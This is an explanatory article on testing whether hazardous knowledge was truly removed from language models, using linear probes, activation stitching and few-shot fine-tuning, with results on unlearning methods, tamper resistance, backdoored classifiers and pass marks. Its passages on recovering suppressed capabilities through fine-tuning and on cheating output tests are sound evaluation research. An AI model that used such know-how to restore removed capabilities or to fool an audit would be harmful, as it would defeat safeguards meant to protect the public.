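# Linear probes as tests of whether a hazardous capability was removed from an AI model

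## Capability removal and the three ways to test it

Capability removal is the claim that an AI model no longer has a capability, rather than merely not showing it. Developers mostly make this claim about hazardous knowledge in language models (the programs behind chatbots), such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Auditors can test the claim in three ways. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to predict something, in this case the correct answer to a question, from the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. Stitching feeds one model's internal numbers into another model. Few-shot fine-tuning briefly trains the model further to see whether the missing capability returns.

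In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) further trained Zephyr-7B, a freely downloadable chat model, to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. Its score on their four-option biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where blind guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell by only one percentage point. If a developer of such a model claimed in its safety documentation that the knowledge was gone, an auditor would have to decide whether to endorse that claim.

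The score has two possible explanations. The training may have destroyed whatever in the model encoded the biology, or it may have left the biology in place and only broken the path from it to the answer. The Center for AI Safety's launch statement for the benchmark, *The WMDP Benchmark*, supported the first explanation, claiming that unlearning, unlike training a model to refuse, removes hazardous knowledge "altogether". But in the research paper, Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it had changed only three layers of the model.

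### Weights, layers and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other positions in the text and outputs updated vectors of the same length. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token.

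The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. Training sets them, and they stay the same while the model is in use. The activations are the vectors themselves, which the model computes afresh for every text. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) uses H(l) for the table of activations at layer l, which has T rows and d columns for a text of T tokens. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers and a d of 4,096, so a question of 100 tokens produces about 13 million activation values. An ordinary test of the model uses its answer and almost none of these values.

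That gap leaves room for suppression, in which a capability is absent from a model's outputs but someone with the right access can still recover it from the weights or activations. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the confusion about unlearning to the mistaken idea that a fact can be deleted from a trained model the way a record is deleted from a database. A model doesn't store a fact in one place where a developer could erase it. The only dependable way to keep a document's influence out of the weights is to train a new model without the document, and even then the model can generalize from the remaining data to something close to what the developer left out. The paper distinguishes removal, which concerns a model's parameters, from suppression, which concerns its outputs, so an auditor has to examine both.

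### What WMDP measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. (The launch statement gives an earlier count of 4,157.) Openly dangerous questions would have helped people seeking to cause harm, so the writers asked about the precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous knowledge. For example, one biology question is about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which any gene therapist would know. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

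Another 122 biology questions were withheld as too sensitive to publish, and they allow a rough check on the proxy. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on the more dangerous ones, though it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

No WMDP question requires a model to plan an experiment, troubleshoot a failed culture or run software against a target. Li and colleagues accept that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. They treat a low score as more informative because a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge needed to help. For a model that has just undergone unlearning, however, that inference holds only if the questions would draw out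 any knowledge that remained, which is the point in dispute.

The multiple-choice format also causes problems. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest of the four options earns 46% on the biology part. A model that scores 40% may therefore know no hazardous biology, and the unlearned Zephyr's 31.2% is lower than this strategy would earn. The paper introduces two stricter versions. One drops the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other hides the options and compares how probable the model finds each answer separately, which works for 1,076 questions. Both still test recall of facts. Work with images or laboratory equipment, or the use of software tools over many steps, would need other tests.

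### How the removal methods act

Unlearning methods change the weights of a finished model. Nearly all of them degrade the model on a "forget" set of hazardous text while preserving it on a "retain" set of harmless text. They differ in which aspect of the model they degrade.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method in the Zephyr case, trains the model to change its activations on hazardous text. It uses a random direction u that stays fixed throughout training. For every token t of hazardous text, training shrinks the squared distance ‖h(t) − c·u‖², where h(t) is the model's activation at a chosen layer and c is a large scaling factor. A second term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model. On hazardous text, the later layers in effect receive large-magnitude noise that they cannot use. Training updates only the chosen layer and the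 two before it. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts RMU among the most common methods and describes its effect as a collapse of all hazardous representations towards a single point.

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) aims at the model's predictions. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, run the original model on hazardous text under two introductions, one attributing the text to an expert in the field and one to a novice. A word that the model finds likelier from the novice goes up in probability, and a word likelier from the expert goes down:

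new probability ∝ old probability × (probability given novice ÷ probability given expert)^η

The exponent η sets how strongly the probabilities are altered. The unlearned model then trains to match them through small additions to its early layers. It learns to write fluently about the forbidden subject, as someone without the knowledge would, whereas a model unlearned with RMU tends to produce gibberish.

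In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe SimNPO, which penalizes a model according to the average log-probability per token it assigns to a response it should forget. An older technique reverses ordinary training, but its loss has no lower bound, so it can ruin the model. SimNPO's penalty levels off at zero as the response becomes improbable, which weakens further training on that response. Dividing by length keeps long responses from dominating the training. According to Sharma and Trivedi, the released SimNPO model for WMDP has changes in all its layers, while the RMU and ELM models have changes only in layers 6 to 8 and 5 to 8, respectively.

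TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) adds a second stage because it is designed to resist attackers who retrain the model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) first apply another safeguard. They then repeatedly simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model on hazardous text, measure how well the attack worked, and adjust the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would work less well. For hazardous knowledge, an attack works less well if the attacked model's predictions stay spread over many possible next words instead of settling on the right one. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model hardened against one set of simulated attackers also withstands a different set.

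Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training text before the model is trained. O'Brien and colleagues flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a list of hazardous-biology keywords. In the stricter version, they dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining text. In the milder version, a small classifier checked part of the flagged material and restored what it classified as harmless. They then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text. A model trained this way never learned the removed material, but it will still use hazardous information that a user pastes into the prompt or a search tool retrieves.

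Filtering requires a new training run for each version of the model, which newer work tries to avoid. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds small modules to the network during pretraining, directs most of what the network learns about each hazardous field into that field's module, and switches the module off for users who should not have access to it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) similarly directs hazardous knowledge into a reserved subset of the weights, which the developer erases afterwards. An auditor would need to know whether any hazardous knowledge leaked into the shared part of the network, because the modules alone do not rule this out.

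### What each tool asks, and what it needs

A linear probe tests whether the correct answer can be read from a model's activations. The auditor runs the unlearned model on four-option questions with known answers and records the activation h at a chosen layer and position. Without changing the model, the auditor then fits a matrix W and an offset b so that the largest of the four values in Wh + b corresponds to the correct option, and checks the probe on questions not used for fitting. Li and colleagues ran this test on RMU because a model might retain the knowledge and still decline to answer. They used half the questions for fitting and half for checking. A probe requires labeled questions and read access to activations. It doesn't require the original model, although comparing the two models helps in judging the result.

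Stitching tests whether the unlearned model's later layers can still use the original model's activations. Both models process the same question. At layer l, the auditor overwrites the activations of the unlearned model (the receiver) with those of the original model (the donor), and the receiver then runs its remaining layers. This is equivalent to running a hybrid model with layers 1 to l from the original and the rest from the unlearned model. Sharma and Trivedi repeat this at each layer and note where the old behavior returns. Their method requires no training, but it does require the original model and the ability to write activations as well as read them.

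A correct answer from the hybrid does not by itself show that the unlearned model kept the knowledge. The donor has processed the question with all its knowledge intact, so, as Sharma and Trivedi acknowledge, the answer may already be in the activations it passes across. At the last layer the test is uninformative, because the only part of the unlearned model still in use is the final step from vector to word. Stitching therefore mainly tests whether the layers after the cut can still use the old signal.

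Few-shot fine-tuning measures how little training brings the capability back. The auditor trains a copy of the model on tens to hundreds of examples from the hazardous domain and tests it again. Roland and colleagues use this method to distinguish removed capabilities from "merely suppressed" ones, with a fixed limit of 512 text sequences (about half a million tokens) in their larger experiments. The limit matters because any model can learn virology with enough data, including one that never knew any. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to partly recover the capability when given more data. The auditor needs permission to change the model's weights and a supply of hazardous text, which somebody has to collect and keep safe.

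The three tests can give different results and all be correct. For example, a removal method might scramble activations at layer 7 and leave layers 8 to 32 unchanged. A probe at layer 20 might then find nothing, because the scrambled signal no longer carries the answer by that layer, while stitching at layer 7 would restore the score immediately. Fine-tuning would show how much training it takes to undo the scrambling.

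A developer auditing its own model has everything these tests require, but an outside auditor does not. Commercial interfaces return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations, and stitching requires the model that the developer least wants to release.

### Why the verdict depends on who can reach the model

When users can only prompt a model and have no access to its weights or activations, suppressing a capability may be enough, provided the suppression holds against every prompt. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this setting, in which a developer can offer the unlearned model to the public and reserve the original for vetted researchers. But it is hard to establish that suppression holds against every prompt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that prompt tests set only a lower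 limit on a model's worst behavior, because there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. They argue for testing the model under harsher conditions than users can impose, much as engineers load a bridge beyond its expected traffic. Such tests are also useful because weights can leak. If they show that a capability was only suppressed, an untried prompt might still bring it out, but they don't prove that a usable attack exists.

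With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer uses the modified model without ever holding its weights. Few-shot fine-tuning is then close to what the service sells, rather than a laboratory exercise. Che and colleagues cite earlier work that broke the refusals of GPT-3.5 with as few as 10 examples. Li and colleagues stress that the developer can still apply unlearning after the customer's training and before serving the model. An audit of such a service should therefore test the model after the training and any later unlearning, because testing only the base model would miss any capability the customer's data restored.

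Developers have no such second chance with downloadable models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and redistribute them, and nobody can recall them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. Even so, Che and colleagues found no mention of tampering tests in Meta's accounts of its pre-release testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

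Stitching is more useful to auditors as a diagnostic than to attackers. Sharma and Trivedi present it as a new vulnerability, but an attacker who can supply the original model's activations already has that model and could query it directly. The realistic danger is fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that any fixed number of training steps marks a safe limit, because someone equipped to run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They expect good hazardous training data to be scarcer than compute. For a model that anyone can download, knowledge that is only suppressed is therefore close to being available, and an auditor who reports removal has to state how much data and training they tried.

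## Deciding what counts as removed

An auditor cannot interpret the score from a probe, a stitching run or a short fine-tune without knowing what a model that lacks the capability would score. Claims of removal usually rest on one of three standards, and a model can meet one while failing another. Under the output standard, the model no longer produces the knowledge. Under the trace standard, nobody can read the knowledge from the model's activations. Under the relearning standard, the knowledge is no easier to restore than in a model that never learned it.

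### How the standards come apart

A developer can meet the output standard just by stopping the model from giving the answer. An image classifier has one output unit for each class, so deleting the unit for the digit 3 produces a model that never answers "3". *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) compared this deletion with 13 other ways of making a small network forget the digit. The deletion and almost all the other methods cut accuracy on the digit to 0.6% or less. But the deletion left every inner layer unchanged, so probes fitted on those layers did exactly as well as before.

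They also prove that a cleverer output test would not help. If a model has truly forgotten, all the features of the original model can still be added to its hidden layer and connected to the output by weights of zero. The enlarged model gives the same output for every input as it did before the addition, yet a probe on its hidden layer can recover whatever it could recover from the original model.

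A model can also fail the relearning standard even when its outputs match those of a model that never saw the unwanted data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained an exposed model on all their data and a clean model on the same data with the unwanted part replaced. They then trained the exposed model to imitate the clean model's output probabilities, and it came to match them closely. When they fine-tuned both models on the unwanted data for 500 steps, the exposed model learned it significantly faster. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same clean model showed no such advantage.

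The relearning standard needs a control model that never learned the knowledge, because the fine-tuning itself may teach it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used such a control when testing image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that forces a wrong answer when it appears in a picture. An edit to the last layer made the trigger look weak, but a single training step on 128 images, 8 of them carrying the trigger, brought its success rate back to between 76% and 100% across trigger types. After the same step, the trigger worked only 1–2% of the time on a classifier that had never learned it.

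### A class the model had never seen

A model can also fail the trace standard without ever having learned the thing in question. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and another from scratch on only nine of the classes. The second model never predicted the missing class, so its accuracy on that class was 0%. The researchers then froze this model and fitted a linear probe on its last-layer activations, using labeled pictures from all ten classes. The probe correctly classified 77% of test pictures of the missing class, compared with 94% for the original model.

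On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the probe reached 85% on a class the retrained model had never seen. That is more than the 75% it reached on the original model, which had trained on the class. (CIFAR-100 has only 100 test pictures per class, so some of this excess may be noise.)

Gao and colleagues attribute the result to transfer, in which features learned for one task are useful for others. A network that can tell cats from trucks has features for fur, wheels and outlines, and some combination of these will also pick out horses. The probe is trained on labeled pictures of horses and only has to find that combination. Part of what it seems to recover therefore comes from its own training labels. The effect weakens as more classes are left out. The probe reached 67% with three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes left out, and 61% with ten of the hundred CIFAR-100 classes left out.

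The retrained model scored 77% on the probe, so an auditor who expected a score near chance, which is 10% here, would have failed it. Gao and colleagues also tested six unlearning methods that all brought output accuracy on the missing class below 0.5%. Two methods that train the model on wrong labels had probe scores of 92–93%, and a third method had 85%. All three scored well above the retrained model, which suggests that they left knowledge in place. The other three methods scored between 62% and 75%, no higher than the retrained model, though they would also fail if the auditor expected a score near chance.

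The 77% applies only to that probe on that model. When Gao and colleagues assigned each picture to the class with the nearest average activation, the same retrained model scored 47%. An auditor therefore has to run the identical probe on the reference model rather than use a figure from another experiment. The same problem should arise with language models. A model trained without any hazardous virology has still learned features from ordinary biology, and a probe fitted on WMDP answers can use those features.

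Several groups now compare an unlearned model's probe scores or activations with those of retrained models. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) reports probe accuracy as a difference from a retrained baseline. Two training runs never produce quite the same network, so Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, retrained ten models with different random seeds and used the spread among them as the normal range. They flag an unlearned model if at least 95% of its comparisons fall outside that range, report no detectable difference if at most 5% do, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. A model inside the range has shown no difference on that measure only, and they do not treat this as proof of forgetting.

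An unlearned model may score close to a retrained model on a probe and still have different activations. The unlearning method SCRUB came within three points of the retrained model on Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 probe. Yong and colleagues compared activations on the forgotten class using a similarity measure on which identical sets score 1. A newly retrained model scored 0.80 against ten other retrained models, while SCRUB scored 0.52, even though its outputs never named the class. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, found the same pattern at a larger scale. After unlearning 100 ImageNet classes, every model they tested had activations closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's.

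Researchers disagree about how to interpret probe scores below the reference. Gao and colleagues count them as better forgetting and propose a method to achieve them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call them over-unlearning, because the method has erased more than retraining would and left a detectable mark. That mark matters if the aim is to hide that somebody asked for a deletion. For hazardous knowledge, a low score is not a safety problem in itself, but it may mean that useful related knowledge was removed too. A capability audit can therefore set an upper limit on the probe score, with no lower limit, and check general ability separately.

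### Why a score near chance proves little

A score near chance can mislead an auditor in the opposite direction. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 documents, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. For each document, they divided the model's prediction error by that of the base model. They used AUC to measure how well this ratio separated the 200 deleted documents from documents never used in the fine-tuning. AUC runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance and a value far from 0.5 in either direction means the ratio separates the two groups.

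The repeated runs had never used the 200 documents, so they should have scored close to 0.5. They did on arXiv abstracts, with 0.474 for Llama and 0.473 for Qwen. On books they scored 0.122 and 0.257, which researchers would usually interpret as a failure to forget. The comparison was probably at fault, because the benchmark's "unseen" books came from a different pool than the deleted ones, so the ratio partly reflected differences between the two kinds of book. When Gulati and Wunder used unused books from the same pool instead, Qwen's score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They tried this repair only after seeing the failure and only on one model, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't settle it.

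Gulati and Wunder then judged three unlearning methods on the arXiv abstracts with Llama, where the reference had passed. To pass, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its AUC had to lie between 0.45 and 0.55.
- Its error on the deleted documents had to move at least half as far as retraining would move it.
- Its error on the kept documents could move by at most a fifth of that distance.
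- Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could rise by at most 10% on kept and fresh documents.

No tested setting passed. One method had four settings whose average AUC was within the chance band, but their perplexity on kept text had risen by factors of between 13 and 49 million. A test that required only chance-level AUC would have passed these four ruined models. The evidence covers two models of at most 1.5 billion weights and concerns individual documents, not capabilities. Capability tests can have the same problem, though, because a ruined model would also score about 25% on WMDP, the level expected from guessing.

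### Testing the pass mark on a reference model

A pass mark can be wrong even when the test is sound. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught made-up facts to nine small open models, using five random seeds for each, for a total of 45 test cases. Each model learned four facts to forget later and four to keep. For each case, they also trained a reference model the same way but without the facts to be forgotten. They then used several unlearning methods to produce 820 candidate models.

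The first pass mark combined a screen for leftover knowledge with two fixed limits. The prediction error on the kept facts could be at most 0.5 nats (the usual unit for such errors), and after relearning the forgotten facts, a candidate had to end up within 0.5 nats of the model that had known everything. Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed, but this reflects the pass mark more than the unlearning methods. The reference model itself passed in only 1 of the 45 cases, and even the model that had just learned the kept facts missed the limit for them in 41 cases.

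The screen performed much better. It checks whether a model assigns higher probability to the forgotten facts than to similar made-up facts it never encountered, relative to the base model. On questions that Yang and Yeung had kept sealed until then, the screen rejected the model with knowledge of the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. Candidates that matched the reference on phrasings used in training still showed traces of the facts, averaging 2.82 nats, when the questions were reworded.

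Yang and Yeung then reset the limits to what the reference achieved, allowing for variation between retraining runs. With these limits, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. Of those candidates, 29 were from the Qwen family, whose retraining runs varied most. A noisy reference makes the limits more lenient, so an auditor should report how much the retraining runs varied. The output tests could still be cheated. When Yang and Yeung took the model that knew the facts and subtracted a fixed amount from its scores for the correct answers, it passed every output test in 12 cases with its knowledge intact.

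They also prove that an audit without a reference model can choose correctly only if the auditor can work out, from what they can observe, how well a model without the training would do. This is possible with made-up facts, because other made-up facts can serve as the comparison. This approach failed on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. A model retrained without the forgotten authors could still guess much about them from the style of the rest, with errors of about 0.5 to 2 nats, while brand-new questions produced errors of about 8 nats. The screen rejected all 16 candidates for every seed. Hazardous biology is probably closer to TOFU than to made-up facts, since much of it follows from textbook biology, so auditors of such claims should expect to need a reference model.

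### What to use when retraining costs too much

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. By this definition, lowering a WMDP score is capability suppression rather than unlearning, because nobody has specified which training documents should lose their influence. They object to low scores as a criterion because a model that refuses every question gets the lowest score, while a properly retrained model might still give partly correct answers.

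They also argue that training data can leave behind general skills. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission and must later undo the training. Even if the model no longer reproduces those solutions, it may still be better at mathematics because of them. Only a comparison with a model that never saw the solutions would show how much of the skill came from them.

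One objection is that retraining a frontier model to check one claim is usually unaffordable, and the developer may no longer have the full data or a record of where it came from. Yoon and colleagues reply that these obstacles limit what a developer can demonstrate but don't change what "removed" means. A developer without a retrained model should name a substitute and explain its shortcomings, or claim only that the model no longer outputs the information.

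A more serious objection for safety audits is that a model retrained without one set of virology papers can learn the same facts from others, so an unlearned model could match it perfectly and still be dangerous. Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may answer questions about those facts, because they are concerned with the influence of particular data. An auditor checking whether a capability was removed must be stricter and choose a reference model that lacks the knowledge, regardless of which documents it was trained on.

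Some substitutes for full retraining take less compute. If the model learned the hazardous knowledge during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage without the relevant data. Yoon and colleagues also suggest retraining a smaller model, or using a version saved before the model was trained on the data. Gulati and Wunder note that an auditor needs only a limited set of retraining runs to validate a test, and can then apply the test to many unlearned models.

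For hazardous biology, the most useful public substitutes are the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which come with an unfiltered model of the same design. Each took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and the filtering added less than 1% to that total. An auditor can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, run the same probe on the result and on a filtered model, and check whether the results differ. The filtered models also withstand far more fine-tuning than unlearned ones, so they can serve as a reference for the relearning standard.

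These reference models are limited because they are small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public biology questions. A probe could probably extract more from a much larger model, which would have richer general features. The auditor can reuse the procedure on a larger model, but should not assume that the same score means the capability is absent.

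### Two kinds of error and the recovered share

An audit produces a false negative, or miss, when it passes a model that still has the capability, and a false positive, or false alarm, when it fails a model that does not. To measure misses, an auditor needs models that certainly retain the capability, such as original models whose outputs have been deliberately blocked. Measuring false alarms requires reference models that lack the capability.

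Raw scores from different tests are hard to compare, so it helps to convert them into a recovered share:

recovered share = (score from the unlearned model − chance) ÷ (original model's score on the same test − chance)

A share of 0% means the test recovered nothing above chance, and 100% means it recovered everything the original model shows. The table applies the formula to Sharma and Trivedi's scores for three unlearned models and to O'Brien and colleagues' scores for their most strictly filtered model, with its unfiltered counterpart as the original. Chance is 25% throughout.

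| Model | Test | Original's score | Model's score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Answers to questions | 65.0% | 30.3% | 13% |
| RMU | Linear probe | 67% | 33% | 19% |
| ELM | Answers to questions | 65.0% | 24.2% | −2% |
| ELM | Linear probe | 67% | 32% | 17% |
| SimNPO | Answers to questions | 65.0% | 46.0% | 53% |
| SimNPO | Linear probe | 67% | 53% | 67% |
| Filtered | Hard-to-guess multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 58% |
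| Filtered | Options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | −5% |

The filtered model's results show why the share also needs a reference. The model shows no hazardous knowledge when the options are hidden, but its share on multiple choice is 58%, higher than SimNPO's share for answers. The original's lead over chance on multiple choice is only 18 points, so modest help from general biology or from clues in the options produces a large share. With a pass mark of 20%, RMU and ELM would pass both of their tests, but the filtered model would fail on multiple choice, most likely a false alarm. Running the same probe on a model that never learned the hazardous knowledge would show whether the 17% recovered from ELM is a trace of that knowledge or what any biology-literate model would show.

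### How many known cases an error rate needs

Suppose an auditor tries a test on n models known to retain the capability, and it catches all of them. If the true miss rate is p and the models are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

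For large n this bound is close to 3/n. With 65 models and no misses, the true miss rate could still be almost 5%. With three models and no misses, it could be 63%. Getting the bound under 5% takes at least 59 models.

The formula assumes that the models are independent, which is rarely true. One of Yang and Yeung's selection rules never chose a suppression method in 45 cases, which gives an upper bound of 6.4% on how often it would. But those cases came from only nine model architectures, and if each architecture counts once, the bound rises to 28.3%.

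The same calculation applies to false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues report results for four main filtered models. A test that correctly passed all four could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 53%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the models share a design and most of their training data.

Too few questions can also make an audit worthless. Yang and Yeung first planned to compare four forgotten facts with four never-learned ones. Eight facts can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so the strongest possible result would occur by chance 1 time in 70. Because they were testing up to 20 candidates at once, they needed a probability of 1 in 400 or lower to reject even one. The screen would have passed all 820 candidates, however much they had retained. With 16 never-learned facts, the probability of the strongest possible result fell to 1 in 4,845, and the screen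 rejected 498 candidates.

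## Fitting and checking a linear probe

Suppose a developer claims to have removed a model's knowledge of beekeeping, a harmless stand-in for hazardous biology. An auditor has 1,200 four-option questions on the subject. One is "How many days does a worker honeybee take to develop from egg to adult?", with the options 16, 21, 24 and 28. (Workers take 21 days, queens 16 and drones 24.) The auditor wants to know whether a probe can identify the correct option from the model's activations, regardless of the model's own answer.

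### The procedure

1. Choose the label. In this example it is the letter of the correct option, A to D. The auditor shuffles the options so that each letter is correct equally often, since a probe could otherwise beat 25% by favoring the commonest letter.
2. Collect the activations. The auditor runs every question through the model and saves the activation at each layer for the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer. For Zephyr-7B, that makes 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers per question.
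3. Divide the questions into 600 for fitting, 200 for choosing among probes (the validation set) and 400 for the final score.
4. Fit one probe per layer on the 600 questions.
5. Choose the layer, and the strength of the penalty described below, by accuracy on the validation set.
6. Score the chosen probe once on the remaining 400 questions.

The token position matters because each position in a language model of this kind receives information only from earlier positions. The activation at the end of option A contains no information about options B to D, so a probe for the letter needs an activation from after the last option.

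The usual fitting method is regularized logistic regression. For an activation h, the probe gives letter k the probability

p(k | h) = exp(w_k·h + b_k) ÷ Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

where each letter has its own weight vector w and offset b. Fitting on n questions, with activations h_i and correct letters y_i, means finding the weights and offsets that minimize

−(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | h_i) + λ Σ_k ‖w_k‖²

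The first term is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct letters. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a probe that separates the fitting questions perfectly could always lower its loss by scaling up its weights, so the fit would never converge. Before fitting, the auditor uses only the fitting questions to rescale each of the 4,096 coordinates to the same mean and variance, because otherwise the penalty would affect some coordinates more than others.

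Auditors commonly overstate a probe's accuracy by reporting the best layer's score on the same questions they used to choose that layer. Measuring accuracy on a fresh set of questions removes this inflation entirely. On 200 questions, random guessing scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the best of 32 independent guessers would score about 31% by chance. The inflation from choosing among layers is smaller, because neighboring layers resemble each other.

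The inflation can be much larger. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, fitted probes to tell passages a model had memorized from paraphrases it had not. For one statistic, they took the best of five layers and counted consistently reversed predictions as successes. When they scrambled the labels, 5% of runs reached 92.9% or more, so an accuracy of 90% would not have been significant at the 5% level.

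### Choosing a label that reflects the capability

A probe can easily learn to distinguish beekeeping texts from astronomy texts, but its success would show only that the model's activations encode a text's topic. They can encode that a question is about bees without encoding how long a worker bee takes to develop. A topic probe might even do better after unlearning with RMU, because scrambling the activations only on hazardous text should make that text easier to distinguish from the rest.

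Subtler labels have the same problem. Rupa and Andy used paraphrases that matched the memorized passages in style and length, but a probe might have picked up some other difference in wording. They therefore also fitted probes to separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorized. In the middle layers, these probes reached about 70% accuracy on GPT-2 Medium and 80% on Mistral-7B. Only accuracy above these levels in the original test could reflect memorization.

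The correct answer is a better label because the probe has to distinguish options within the same question. An auditor can set this up in two ways. A letter probe reads one activation at the end of the prompt and predicts A, B, C or D. An option probe reads one activation for each option, estimates the probability that the option is right, and picks the highest. (Its raw accuracy is misleading, because a probe that called every option wrong would be right 75% of the time.)

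Sharma and Trivedi fitted both kinds to Zephyr-7B and the three unlearned versions:

| Model | Letter probe | Recovered share | Option probe | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| RMU | 33% | 19% | 48% | 61% |
| ELM | 32% | 17% | 51% | 68% |
| SimNPO | 53% | 67% | 59% | 89% |

RMU and ELM pass the letter probe at a pass mark of 20% but fail the option probe badly. One explanation is that unlearning left some information about whether each option is correct, but disrupted the later step in which the model compares the options and chooses a letter. The letter probe would then miss knowledge that the option probe detects.

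The option probe is also more likely to pick up clues in the options themselves, since an activation at the end of an option could easily reflect the option's length. Its scores of 48% for RMU and 51% for ELM are only slightly above the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got by always choosing the longest option. Much of the apparent knowledge could therefore come from option length, and an auditor can't tell from the scores alone. To check, the auditor can fit a second probe on length alone, drop the questions that can be answered from length, or run the option probe on a reference model, whose score would benefit from the same clues. A large gap between the two kinds of probe calls for these checks, so it makes sense to fit both.

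### Why accuracy on the fitting questions means nothing

In a plane, a straight line can split three points into any two groups, provided the points don't all lie on one line. With four points, there are always some groupings that no line can separate. The limit rises by one with each added dimension, so in 4,096 dimensions it is 4,097 points.

To see why, take 64 activations and give each an arbitrary label y of +1 or −1. A probe that fits them perfectly has to satisfy 64 equations of the form

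w·h_i + b = y_i

The 4,096 weights and the offset make 4,097 unknowns. If the activations are in general position, meaning that none of these equations is redundant, every one of the 2⁶⁴ possible labelings has a 4,033-dimensional family of solutions. For four letters, the auditor can solve one such system per letter. A probe can therefore reach 100% on 64 beekeeping questions even if someone assigned the "correct" letters at random.

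The public biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, far fewer than 4,097. A probe could fit the entire benchmark even if the answers were assigned at random, so only held-out questions can count as evidence.

A probe fitted on few examples can also miss knowledge that the model has. Thousands of directions fit 64 questions equally well, and most of them do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on new questions. The penalty selects a solution with small weights, which often generalizes better but may not be the right one. If a probe fitted on 64 questions scores 27% on new ones, the model may lack the knowledge, or 64 questions may have been too few to find the direction.

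Running the same test on the original model helps to tell these cases apart. If a probe fitted on the same 64 questions also scores 27% on the original, which certainly contains the knowledge, the test has too little data to detect anything. The auditor should then add questions until the probe's score on the original levels off, and judge the unlearned model only with that many questions.

### Checks on a good score

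The simplest check is to shuffle the labels of the fitting questions and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The score on new questions should fall to chance. Sharma and Trivedi's shuffled probes scored between 23% and 28%. A higher score suggests a fault in the procedure, such as copies of the same question in both the fitting and the scoring set. Passing shows that the real labels follow a pattern the probe can use, but that pattern may be option length or some other clue.

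Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a harder check for probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these control tags only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

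| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
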